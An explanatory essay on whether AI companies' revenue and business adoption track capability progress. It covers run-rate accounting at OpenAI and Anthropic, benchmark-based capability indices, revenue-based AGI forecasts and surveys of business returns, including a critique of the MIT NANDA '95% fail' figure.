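# AI revenue and business adoption as signals of capability progress

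## What revenue, adoption and benchmarks each measure

People usually judge how fast artificial intelligence is improving by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers and outside groups use to score AI models. Some researchers also look at how much customers pay for the models, how many businesses use them, and whether those businesses earn or save money as a result. Most of the evidence about payment comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, report that both companies' revenue is growing about as fast as that of any company their size ever has, or faster.

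Revenue attracts interest as a signal of capability because benchmarks have two weaknesses. First, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Once the best models all score near 100%, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Second, if developers train a model on similar problems, or let the test questions slip into its training data, its score rises by more than the underlying skill. Memorising test answers does not increase what customers pay, so revenue has some appeal as a check from outside the laboratory.

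People discussing AI progress often confuse capability, adoption, revenue and return. Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone pays for it. Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use AI, and how much they use it. Revenue is the money the AI company takes in. Return is the customer's measurable gain in profit or savings.

Revenue, adoption and financial return can diverge within a single firm. For example, a hypothetical accounting firm buys AI licences for all 200 of its staff, and 40 of them use the model every week. The AI company earns revenue on 200 licences. A survey of firms counts one more adopter, while a survey of workers shows that a fifth of the staff use AI. If those 40 people finish their work early but the firm keeps its fees and payroll the same, its financial return is nil. Diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to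 more users and uses, has increased, while the model's capability has stayed the same.

A product can have a huge number of users and earn little from each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year. That is less than $20 a year per weekly user, even if all of that revenue came from ChatGPT. Surveys of companies also tend to find much more adoption than return.

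### How researchers put capability on one scale

To compare money with capability over several years, one needs a measure of capability that outlasts any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt. It rests on the method of Ho and colleagues, who give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assume that the score depends on the gap between them:

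score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores climb on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4, a model half a unit above that point scores about 88%, and one half a unit below it scores about 12%. C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that best fit 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared because other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers fixed it to an old benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The ECI applies the method to newer data and rescales the numbers.

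A single number hides differences between a model's skills, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A customer who buys a model to write software is paying for its programming skill and may not care how well it handles images.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in units that are easier to picture. Its researchers estimate how long various tasks take a skilled person, then have models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, often 50%. Ho and colleagues compared the logarithm of these horizons with their own capability scale and found a close match, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale,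 a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in capability corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four or five months. Revenue has also grown by multiples, so it should be put on a logarithmic scale too for a fair comparison with the ECI. The agreement between the two capability measures is only partly reassuring, because both come from tasks that researchers set and score.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

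Most headlines about AI revenue give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month multiplied by 12. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. By this method, a company that took in $100 million of usage fees in 28 days and $50 million of monthly subscription fees would report a run rate of $1.9 billion on $150 million of actual revenue.

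Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic had to disclose its recognised revenue in the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 and then amended. The first amendment put revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

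The two measures diverged widely in that first quarter. On 6 April, days after it ended, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, while four times the quarter's recognised revenue is only about $19 billion. Both numbers can be right, because the run rate more than tripled during those three months and revenue in the final weeks was far above the quarter's average. The gap narrows when growth is slower. Four times third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, and the run rate on that quarter's last day was about $71 billion.

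A run rate also doesn't guarantee future income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic warns in the filing that the figure is not a forecast, that no outsider has verified it, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include money from customers later found to have broken its usage rules. One customer's overspending can also inflate the figure. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) repeats a story that an anonymous consultant told Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. If the story is true and all of that spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate under Anthropic's formula.

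### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures do not line up

OpenAI and Anthropic annualise their sales in much the same way but differ in how much of a sale they count as revenue. Many customers use the models through a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure, which keeps part of the payment. Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue and treats the platform's share as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share on some of these sales.

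If, for example, a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. Both companies keep $80 for the same service, but Anthropic's reported revenue is 25% higher.

Accounting rules allow both treatments. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale or an agent in someone else's. A principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that if the company booked only its own share, its figure would be 6 to 10% lower. That would reduce its October 2026 run rate from $81 billion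 to between $73 billion and $76 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI.

OpenAI's reported run rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026 included payments from Microsoft for selling OpenAI's models to Azure customers, although those payments had stopped around April. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) attributes this to a person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site.

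### The record from 2024 to late 2026

The combined figures below, which run up to August 2026, come from You and Bye. Epoch AI assembles such data from company announcements and press reports, and warns that the reports may be off in timing or accuracy. The separate figures come from reports with slightly different dates, so the columns do not always add up.

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Combined |
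|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | over $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | nearly $50 billion | about $71 billion | about $120 billion |
| Latest | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (31 October) | about $130 billion |

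The two companies' combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that revenue across the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August.

OpenAI's figure for the start of 2026 is an inference from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), which describes the August rate as roughly double that of the end of 2025. Anthropic's run rate through 2026 is better documented, in company announcements that Willison collects: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic's prospectus has since given good reason to believe these figures. Its second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $46 billion,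 which is consistent with a run rate that passed $30 billion around the start of the quarter and $47 billion in the middle of it. Before the prospectus came out, some commentators dismissed the figures because they came from Anthropic. Willison replied that lying to investors in a funding round would be securities fraud, and that a prospectus would expose the lie.

### How far to trust a leaked run rate

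Much of the record comes from unnamed sources. Some of their claims can be checked against Anthropic's filings, and several hold up well. In May 2026 Willison quoted a Reuters Breakingviews column in which an unnamed source described Anthropic's run-rate formula, and the description matches the one in the prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gave a figure for the end of July that is consistent with the run rate of $71 billion two months later. In mid-October Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17 billion last quarter* relayed American reports that the company had told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. The filed figure was $16.956 billion.

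A press report in September 2026 that Anthropic's run rate had passed $100 billion fails the same check. Ehsan works back from the October run rate in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to about $71 billion on 30 September, which makes the leaked figure some 40% too high. Recognised revenue also suggests that it was too high. A run rate of $100 billion a year means about $8.3 billion a month. If September had brought in that much, July and August together would have brought in the remaining $8.6 billion of the quarter's revenue, a pace of about $52 billion a year. But Anthropic's run rate had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July.

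Reporting on OpenAI contained an error of almost the same size. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing sources familiar with its finances. Nine days later, the Financial Times put the figure at close to $50 billion. Dina's reconstruction includes conflicting accounts of where the higher figure came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI, and The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

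The mistake may have been applying the 70% growth to the wrong starting figure. If the rate was $50 billion after growing by 70%, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. An investor who instead applied the 70% to the $40 billion reported for mid-August would get $68 billion.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus that could settle the matter. The latest figure for its annualized revenue is about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. It comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which names no source. The figure agrees with what OpenAI reportedly told investors in October, but it is well below the $70 billion that the company expected to reach by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg.

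## The case that revenue tracks capability better than benchmarks

People who prefer revenue to benchmarks argue that a company can't easily inflate what its customers pay, that a dollar is a better-defined unit than a point on a test, and that customers keep paying only for what they find useful. When OpenAI reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, Willison (2025) called the figure a useful indicator of where the generative AI industry was heading. A commentary in The Information argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue forecasts should be taken seriously because people "clearly want what they are selling".

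Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, goes much further and trusts revenue more than almost anything else as a guide to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Larsen argues that revenue is closer to AI's effects on the world than benchmark scores or computing power are.

### What You and Bye claim

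You and Bye make the narrower claim that revenue is "a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI", noting that customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models in August 2026. In the short run, they take the year's growth to mean that AI had become substantially more useful than several months earlier. They don't propose replacing benchmarks with revenue, and one of their scenarios uses both. If benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly for another year, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue passes $300 billion, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if capability stops improving in August 2027.

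Their post appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose articles give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. When Epoch AI launched its collection of company data in September 2025, it wrote that revenue and usage track how AI is already affecting the world, which is a claim about impact rather than capability. In an analysis of data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year and projected that it would exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it did reach about $20 billion. You and Bye had thought it natural for growth to slow as the companies got bigger, so they were surprised when it sped up in 2026.

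### Gaming and units

Customers bring tasks that the developer did not choose, so tuning a model to those tasks is harder than tuning it to a known test. Because most customers can leave at any time, revenue also reflects what they currently think of the product.

Revenue can still mislead, because customers sometimes leave licences unused or overspend by accident, and AI companies account for revenue differently. The accounting differences are small next to growth of several hundred per cent a year, and matter mainly when comparing two companies.

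To say that AI is improving faster or slower, we need a scale whose units each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no capability measure has this property. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but isn't 50% better. The ECI has the same problem because the S-curve it assumes determines how much capability a given rise in score represents, and a different curve fits the same scores about equally well.

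Time horizons are measured in minutes, which looks like a more natural unit, but treating capability as proportional to them gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, this single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The essay's more basic concern is that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. The ECI began to rise faster in mid-2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which these models are especially good at. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in tests.

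Money has a true zero and $20 billion is twice $10 billion, so the essay's author thinks economic indicators may be the least bad summary of AI progress, while warning that subsidised demand and other factors can distort them. But the dollar is a natural unit of value to customers, not of capability. A small gain in reliability might turn a coding assistant that nobody trusts into one that a company buys for every programmer, while a large gain in pure mathematics might add little revenue.

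Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are the best example of revenue revealing something that a benchmark missed. METR's time horizons stayed on trend when Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, although programmers' work changed a great deal around then. Revenue did break from its trend, with Anthropic's run rate more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a critical threshold with Opus 4.5. The y-axis essay also raises the possibility that earlier models were already good enough, and that products and people's habits took time to catch up. If so, the jump in revenue came late and reflected diffusion more than a sudden gain in capability.

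Benchmark results can also be available sooner than revenue data, since researchers can test a model on or before the day of its release. Burnham (2026) notes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. If models began to handle whole, messy jobs, Burnham would expect revenue to keep growing fast. A good test of such jobs could provide an early sign of that growth.

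### Why sustained growth counts as evidence

A software company typically finds one successful product, grows very fast for a year or two, and then slows down as it runs out of new customers. Few companies improve their products enough to repeat that growth several times. If an AI company keeps growing that fast, the most likely reason is that its newer models can do useful things the older ones couldn't.

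You and Bye describe this as a series of stacked S-curves, where each new level of capability sets off a burst of growth that then levels off. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started the next curve. You and Bye leave open how many more curves there are, and how much of the growth comes from new capabilities rather than wider use of existing ones.

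The growth is unusual. Epoch AI found only seven US companies in the past 50 years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Anthropic's run rate went from about $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. Comparing a run rate with annual sales makes Anthropic's growth look faster, but not by enough to explain a difference of years.

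Revenue can grow rapidly for reasons other than better products. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the video-calling company Zoom and the vaccine maker Moderna each at least doubled their sales from one quarter to the next, but neither could sustain that growth. No comparable emergency has pushed customers towards AI, so better products are a more plausible explanation for its revenue growth. Even so, better products need not lead to AGI. In a reply to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay that recommends extrapolating benchmark and revenue trends, Yarrow Bouchard argues that the growth is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are worth paying for but don't lead to AGI.

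According to You and Bye, the thing to watch is when growth starts to slow. It may have started to. The two companies' combined run rate rose by about a quarter in the two to three months between August and the latest figures. At the pace of the first eight months of 2026, it would have risen by about half or more.

### Larsen's argument from revenue to AGI

Larsen's argument, made in 2026, has two premises:

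1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may continue to do so.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

On this trend, Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. AGI would therefore arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Larsen defines AGI as AI so useful that removing it would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would.

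Larsen sets the upper limit at $10 trillion, which is roughly a tenth of the world economy. If one company earned that much, the whole AI industry might account for half of the economy or more, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless AI could do most kinds of work. The reason for the lower limit of $100 billion is weaker. Larsen chose it because AGI seemed unlikely before the end of 2026, but revenue of that size doesn't require anything like AGI, since Walmart takes in about seven times as much.

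Larsen is less confident of the first premise, tenfold annual growth, than of the second, and expects growth to slow. The first premise has held up well so far. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Tenfold annual growth would have raised it to about $61 billion by the end of October 2026, and it reached $81 billion. But Anthropic gained much of that lead in the first quarter. In October the run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion, a pace of roughly fivefold growth a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, doubts the first premise because Anthropic's computing power is growing much more slowly than tenfold a year.

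Critics called the argument circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion a year only once it has AGI, then a forecast of $10 trillion already assumes AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will reject the revenue forecast. By the same reasoning, one could see a puppy double in size in a few weeks, project that it will grow as big as a house, and conclude that it belongs to a giant breed.

Larsen's defenders replied that puppies are known to stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do any work that people do, so a critic needs a specific reason to expect its growth to stop. They also restated the argument without the term AGI, saying that if revenue keeps growing at its current speed, Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The main critic accepted that version. The objection shows that only revenue already earned can serve as independent evidence for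 AGI. The remaining dispute is whether the trend will continue.

If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and not a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will reshape the economy.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks extrapolating AI revenue in a straight line is a bad default, even on a logarithmic scale, because successful start-ups' growth usually slows a great deal as they get bigger. The history of start-ups is also a poor guide to AGI. No company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster who relied on that record would conclude that AGI will never come. Lifland argues that one can't predict how the revenue trend will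 change without thinking about what the models will be able to do. This weakens the case for using revenue as a substitute for measuring capability.

### A model that ties revenue to the ECI

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to solve this problem by making revenue depend on capability instead of the date. They want to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate how capable such a system must be in three ways, using METR's time horizons, revenue, and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies).

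For the revenue method, they compare the ECI with the annualised revenue of the leading model developer. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which one can write as

R = R₀ × 10^(ΔECI/15)

where R₀ is revenue at the start and ΔECI is the number of points gained since then. A gain of 15 points multiplies revenue by 10. A gain of 5 points multiplies it by the cube root of 10, or about 2.2, and a single point adds about 17%. The model has the ECI rising by 15 points a year at present, which gives the same tenfold growth as Larsen's first premise. The difference appears if progress changes speed. If a shortage of data centres held the ECI to 5 points next year, the formula would predict growth of 2.2 times, while Larsen's trend would still predict 10.

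To get a date from this, the forecasters also have to guess how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale. Even if those stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI.

Lifland and colleagues adjust for these problems by judgement, assuming that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. With the ECI still rising 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue corresponds to a gain of 18 to 21 points, and a 5-point gain multiplies revenue by only 1.7 to 1.9. The lower rate also fits the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew five- to sixfold a year from the start of 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic's tenfold growth came partly from overtaking OpenAI, and a company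 can take customers from a rival without any advance in the best available models.

The three forecasters give coding uplift the most weight. They have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of how much its maker would earn. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar arrival dates. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the resulting dates. But the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simpler uplift model before choosing the inputs for that method. Their overall median forecasts in August 2026 ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, so the forecaster's judgement seems to have mattered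 more than the choice of method.

The close fit between revenue and the ECI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that rise steadily will fit each other well. If a bottled water brand's sales had grown tenfold a year while the ECI rose by 15 points a year, the same formula would fit them perfectly. Stronger evidence would be revenue growth that sped up whenever capability growth did. In 2024, however, the ECI began to rise faster while OpenAI's revenue growth slowed from more than tenfold to threefold. This is only a rough check, since OpenAI started 2023 from a tiny base and customers may take a year or more to respond to better models. The two companies' combined revenue growth did pick up in 2025 and again in 2026.

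### How forecasts of revenue and benchmarks turned out

Forecasts made before the recent growth offer another way to compare revenue with benchmarks. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions by AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Most of these forecasters underestimated both revenue and benchmark results.

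| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's run rate | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

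These results are what one would expect if rising capability drove both benchmark scores and revenue. They could also arise if forecasters are generally cautious and underestimate anything that grows quickly. Todd attributes some of the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would last.

*AI 2027* evidently underestimated how much customers would pay for a given level of capability. Lifland and colleagues judge that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario, yet the largest company's revenue was about 70% higher than the scenario predicted. Todd, by contrast, overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make up most of that market, had reached about $130 billion by the latest count, even though models had far exceeded Todd's forecasts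 on both tests.

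## The case that businesses gain little from AI

If customers pay AI companies more because the models have become more useful, some of the benefit should appear in the customers' own accounts. Sceptics say it mostly doesn't. Their best-known evidence is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that works on infrastructure for AI agents. It stated that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting no return. The number became famous that August, when Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported in Fortune that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

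### Where the 95% comes from

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The 95% comes from subtracting the last figure in one of their charts, 5%, from 100%. The chart shows the share of organisations that reached each stage with task-specific tools, which are built or bought for a particular job such as reviewing contracts, and with general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

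| Stage | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

Out of 100 organisations, then, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool, another 40 looked but didn't try one, 15 ran a pilot that didn't succeed, and 5 succeeded. The 95% counts all 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. Of the 20 that did run one, a quarter succeeded, so the chart implies a failure rate for pilots of 75%. With chatbots, 80% of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. (Challapally and colleagues put this at about 83%, which doesn't follow from their own chart.)

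In the text, the 5% refers variously to organisations that get any return, pilots "extracting millions in value", custom tools that reach production, and enterprises that use AI in their workflows at scale. Journalists repeated different versions. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) wrote of organisations with no return, while Estrada wrote of pilots and described the successful 5% as those with rapidly accelerating revenue. The chart supports only the claim that 5% of organisations had successfully implemented a task-specific tool.

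"Successfully" also has an unusual meaning here. A task-specific tool passed if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained improvement in productivity, profit or both, and nobody had to check this against the accounts. A tool that saved a modest amount of money would fail this standard, so a tool that failed may still have produced a return. The 95% figure also excludes the 40% of organisations that succeeded with chatbots. Challapally and colleagues justify this by arguing that chatbots mainly raise individual productivity and not profit, but they accepted productivity gains alone as success for task-specific tools.

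The sample is small. The researchers describe the chart as "directionally accurate" and say it rests on interviews. If all 52 organisations contributed to it, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. Even in a random sample, three successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and organisations that agree to be interviewed about AI are not a random sample. Several commentators attacked the method within weeks, including Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, which trains marketers to use AI.

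Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with the chart. Tools companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33% of the time. Both rates are higher than the quarter of pilots that succeeded. Some deployed tools may have failed to produce a marked improvement, which would explain the gap. But in a table elsewhere in the report, almost the same two numbers appear as shares of all deployments rather than as deployment rates.

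The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. The report lists only one reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, who is also one of its four authors. It warns companies that they have little time left to choose AI agents that learn, and it names NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will determine which suppliers succeed. The interviews still have some value, but a group developing a replacement for today's tools has a reason to dwell on those tools' failures.

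### What the interviews say about the models

Challapally and colleagues blamed a "learning gap" rather than weak models. They said most corporate AI tools don't remember feedback, adapt to a company's way of working or improve with use. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide the conversation until she got what she needed. The supplier said its tool used the same underlying technology. If so, the firm's poor return was due to the product built around the model rather than the model itself.

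Employees' private use of AI can also make them more productive without their employer recording an AI project or a return. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of the companies reported regularly using personal AI accounts for their jobs. The second figure is a share of companies, although the report's chart labels it as a share of employees, so a company where three people use ChatGPT every day counts the same as one where everybody does.

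Some of the interview evidence does concern the models' abilities. When the researchers asked what stopped pilots from spreading, concern about the quality of the model's output came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. For quick jobs such as emails and summaries, 70% of respondents preferred AI to a junior colleague, but for complex projects lasting weeks, 90% preferred a person. The same lawyer wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it repeated its mistakes and forgot what clients liked. The researchers call this poor integration, but it is also a missing ability, since a junior colleague can learn from correction.

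All of this describes early 2025, before the coding agents that coincided with Anthropic's fastest growth.

### Larger and newer surveys

Better evidence than NANDA's also shows that returns are limited. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), the economists Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent firms of different sizes and industries. About 70% of the firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey asked companies about profit in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a very large sample of American businesses, but it asks about AI use, not results.

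| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, early 2025 | People at 52 organisations | Whether a task-specific tool had markedly improved productivity or profit | 5% had such a tool |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | Whether AI had affected employment or productivity over three years | Over 80% reported no effect |
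| McKinsey, August 2026 | People at companies worldwide | Whether AI had had any effect on operating profit | 37% reported an effect, unchanged |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses | Whether the business uses AI | About 25% use it |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. McKinsey counts an effect of any size, so its 37% is compatible with very small gains. The Census Bureau gives a family restaurant the same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff, which makes its figure much lower than one weighted by employment would be. The same survey found that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues probably give the best picture of typical firms, since they chose their sample more carefully than NANDA did and asked directly about productivity. The executives they surveyed did expect larger gains in the future, predicting that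 AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

McKinsey's unchanged figure is striking because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown several-fold over the previous year. But the figure counts companies that report *any* effect, so it doesn't rise when companies that had already answered yes see bigger gains. It could also stay flat if a small group of heavy users accounted for most of the growth in spending.

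Company accounts don't rely on executives' impressions. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) relays an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. At 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms, neither profit margins nor inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen.

Flat margins are weak evidence against AI being useful. If a company with $1 billion of revenue spends $2 million on AI and saves $4 million, it doubles its money, but its margin rises by only 0.2 percentage points, less than margins often move in an ordinary year. Competition can also force companies to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is more informative, because large productivity gains across the economy should eventually let each worker produce more to sell. It suggests that the gains so far are small compared with the size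 of these companies, even if each dollar spent on AI earns a good return.

### Missing abilities or slow organisations

Weak returns would count against capability only if they occurred because the models lack abilities that businesses need. They could also occur because businesses are slow to use the abilities the models have.

In several essays in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that large companies have failed to transform their work with AI because the models lack abilities that human workers have, not because managers are stodgy. Employees become valuable over months as they learn how the company works and notice their own mistakes, but a model's improvement within one conversation is gone by the next. Patel argues that models would spread very quickly if they really matched skilled employees. An AI worker could read all of a company's documents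 in minutes, while a new recruit takes months to settle in, and a company could copy an AI worker it liked instead of risking a bad hire. He also argues that because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, AI companies that earn a tiny fraction of that must be selling something much less useful. The latest combined run rate, about $130 billion, is only 1.3% of $10 trillion.

The main statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged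 whole factories around the flow of production and trained and organised workers to match. On this view, low returns are normal for a young general-purpose technology and are weak evidence of how capable it is.

NANDA's interviews offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The best-performing mid-sized companies told the researchers they took 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer. The comparison favors the mid-sized companies because it sets the best of them against large companies in general. But both groups could buy the same models, so the difference is hard to explain by abilities the models lack.

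The two positions also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a model which can do a task may not do it reliably, and that organisations have good reason to be cautious where errors have serious consequences. Patel would call unreliability a missing ability. If a hospital holds off because a model makes dangerous mistakes one time in fifty, the technology is causing the delay. The hospital's own procedures are the obstacle if it is still waiting years after the mistakes have stopped.

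### Testing models on real work

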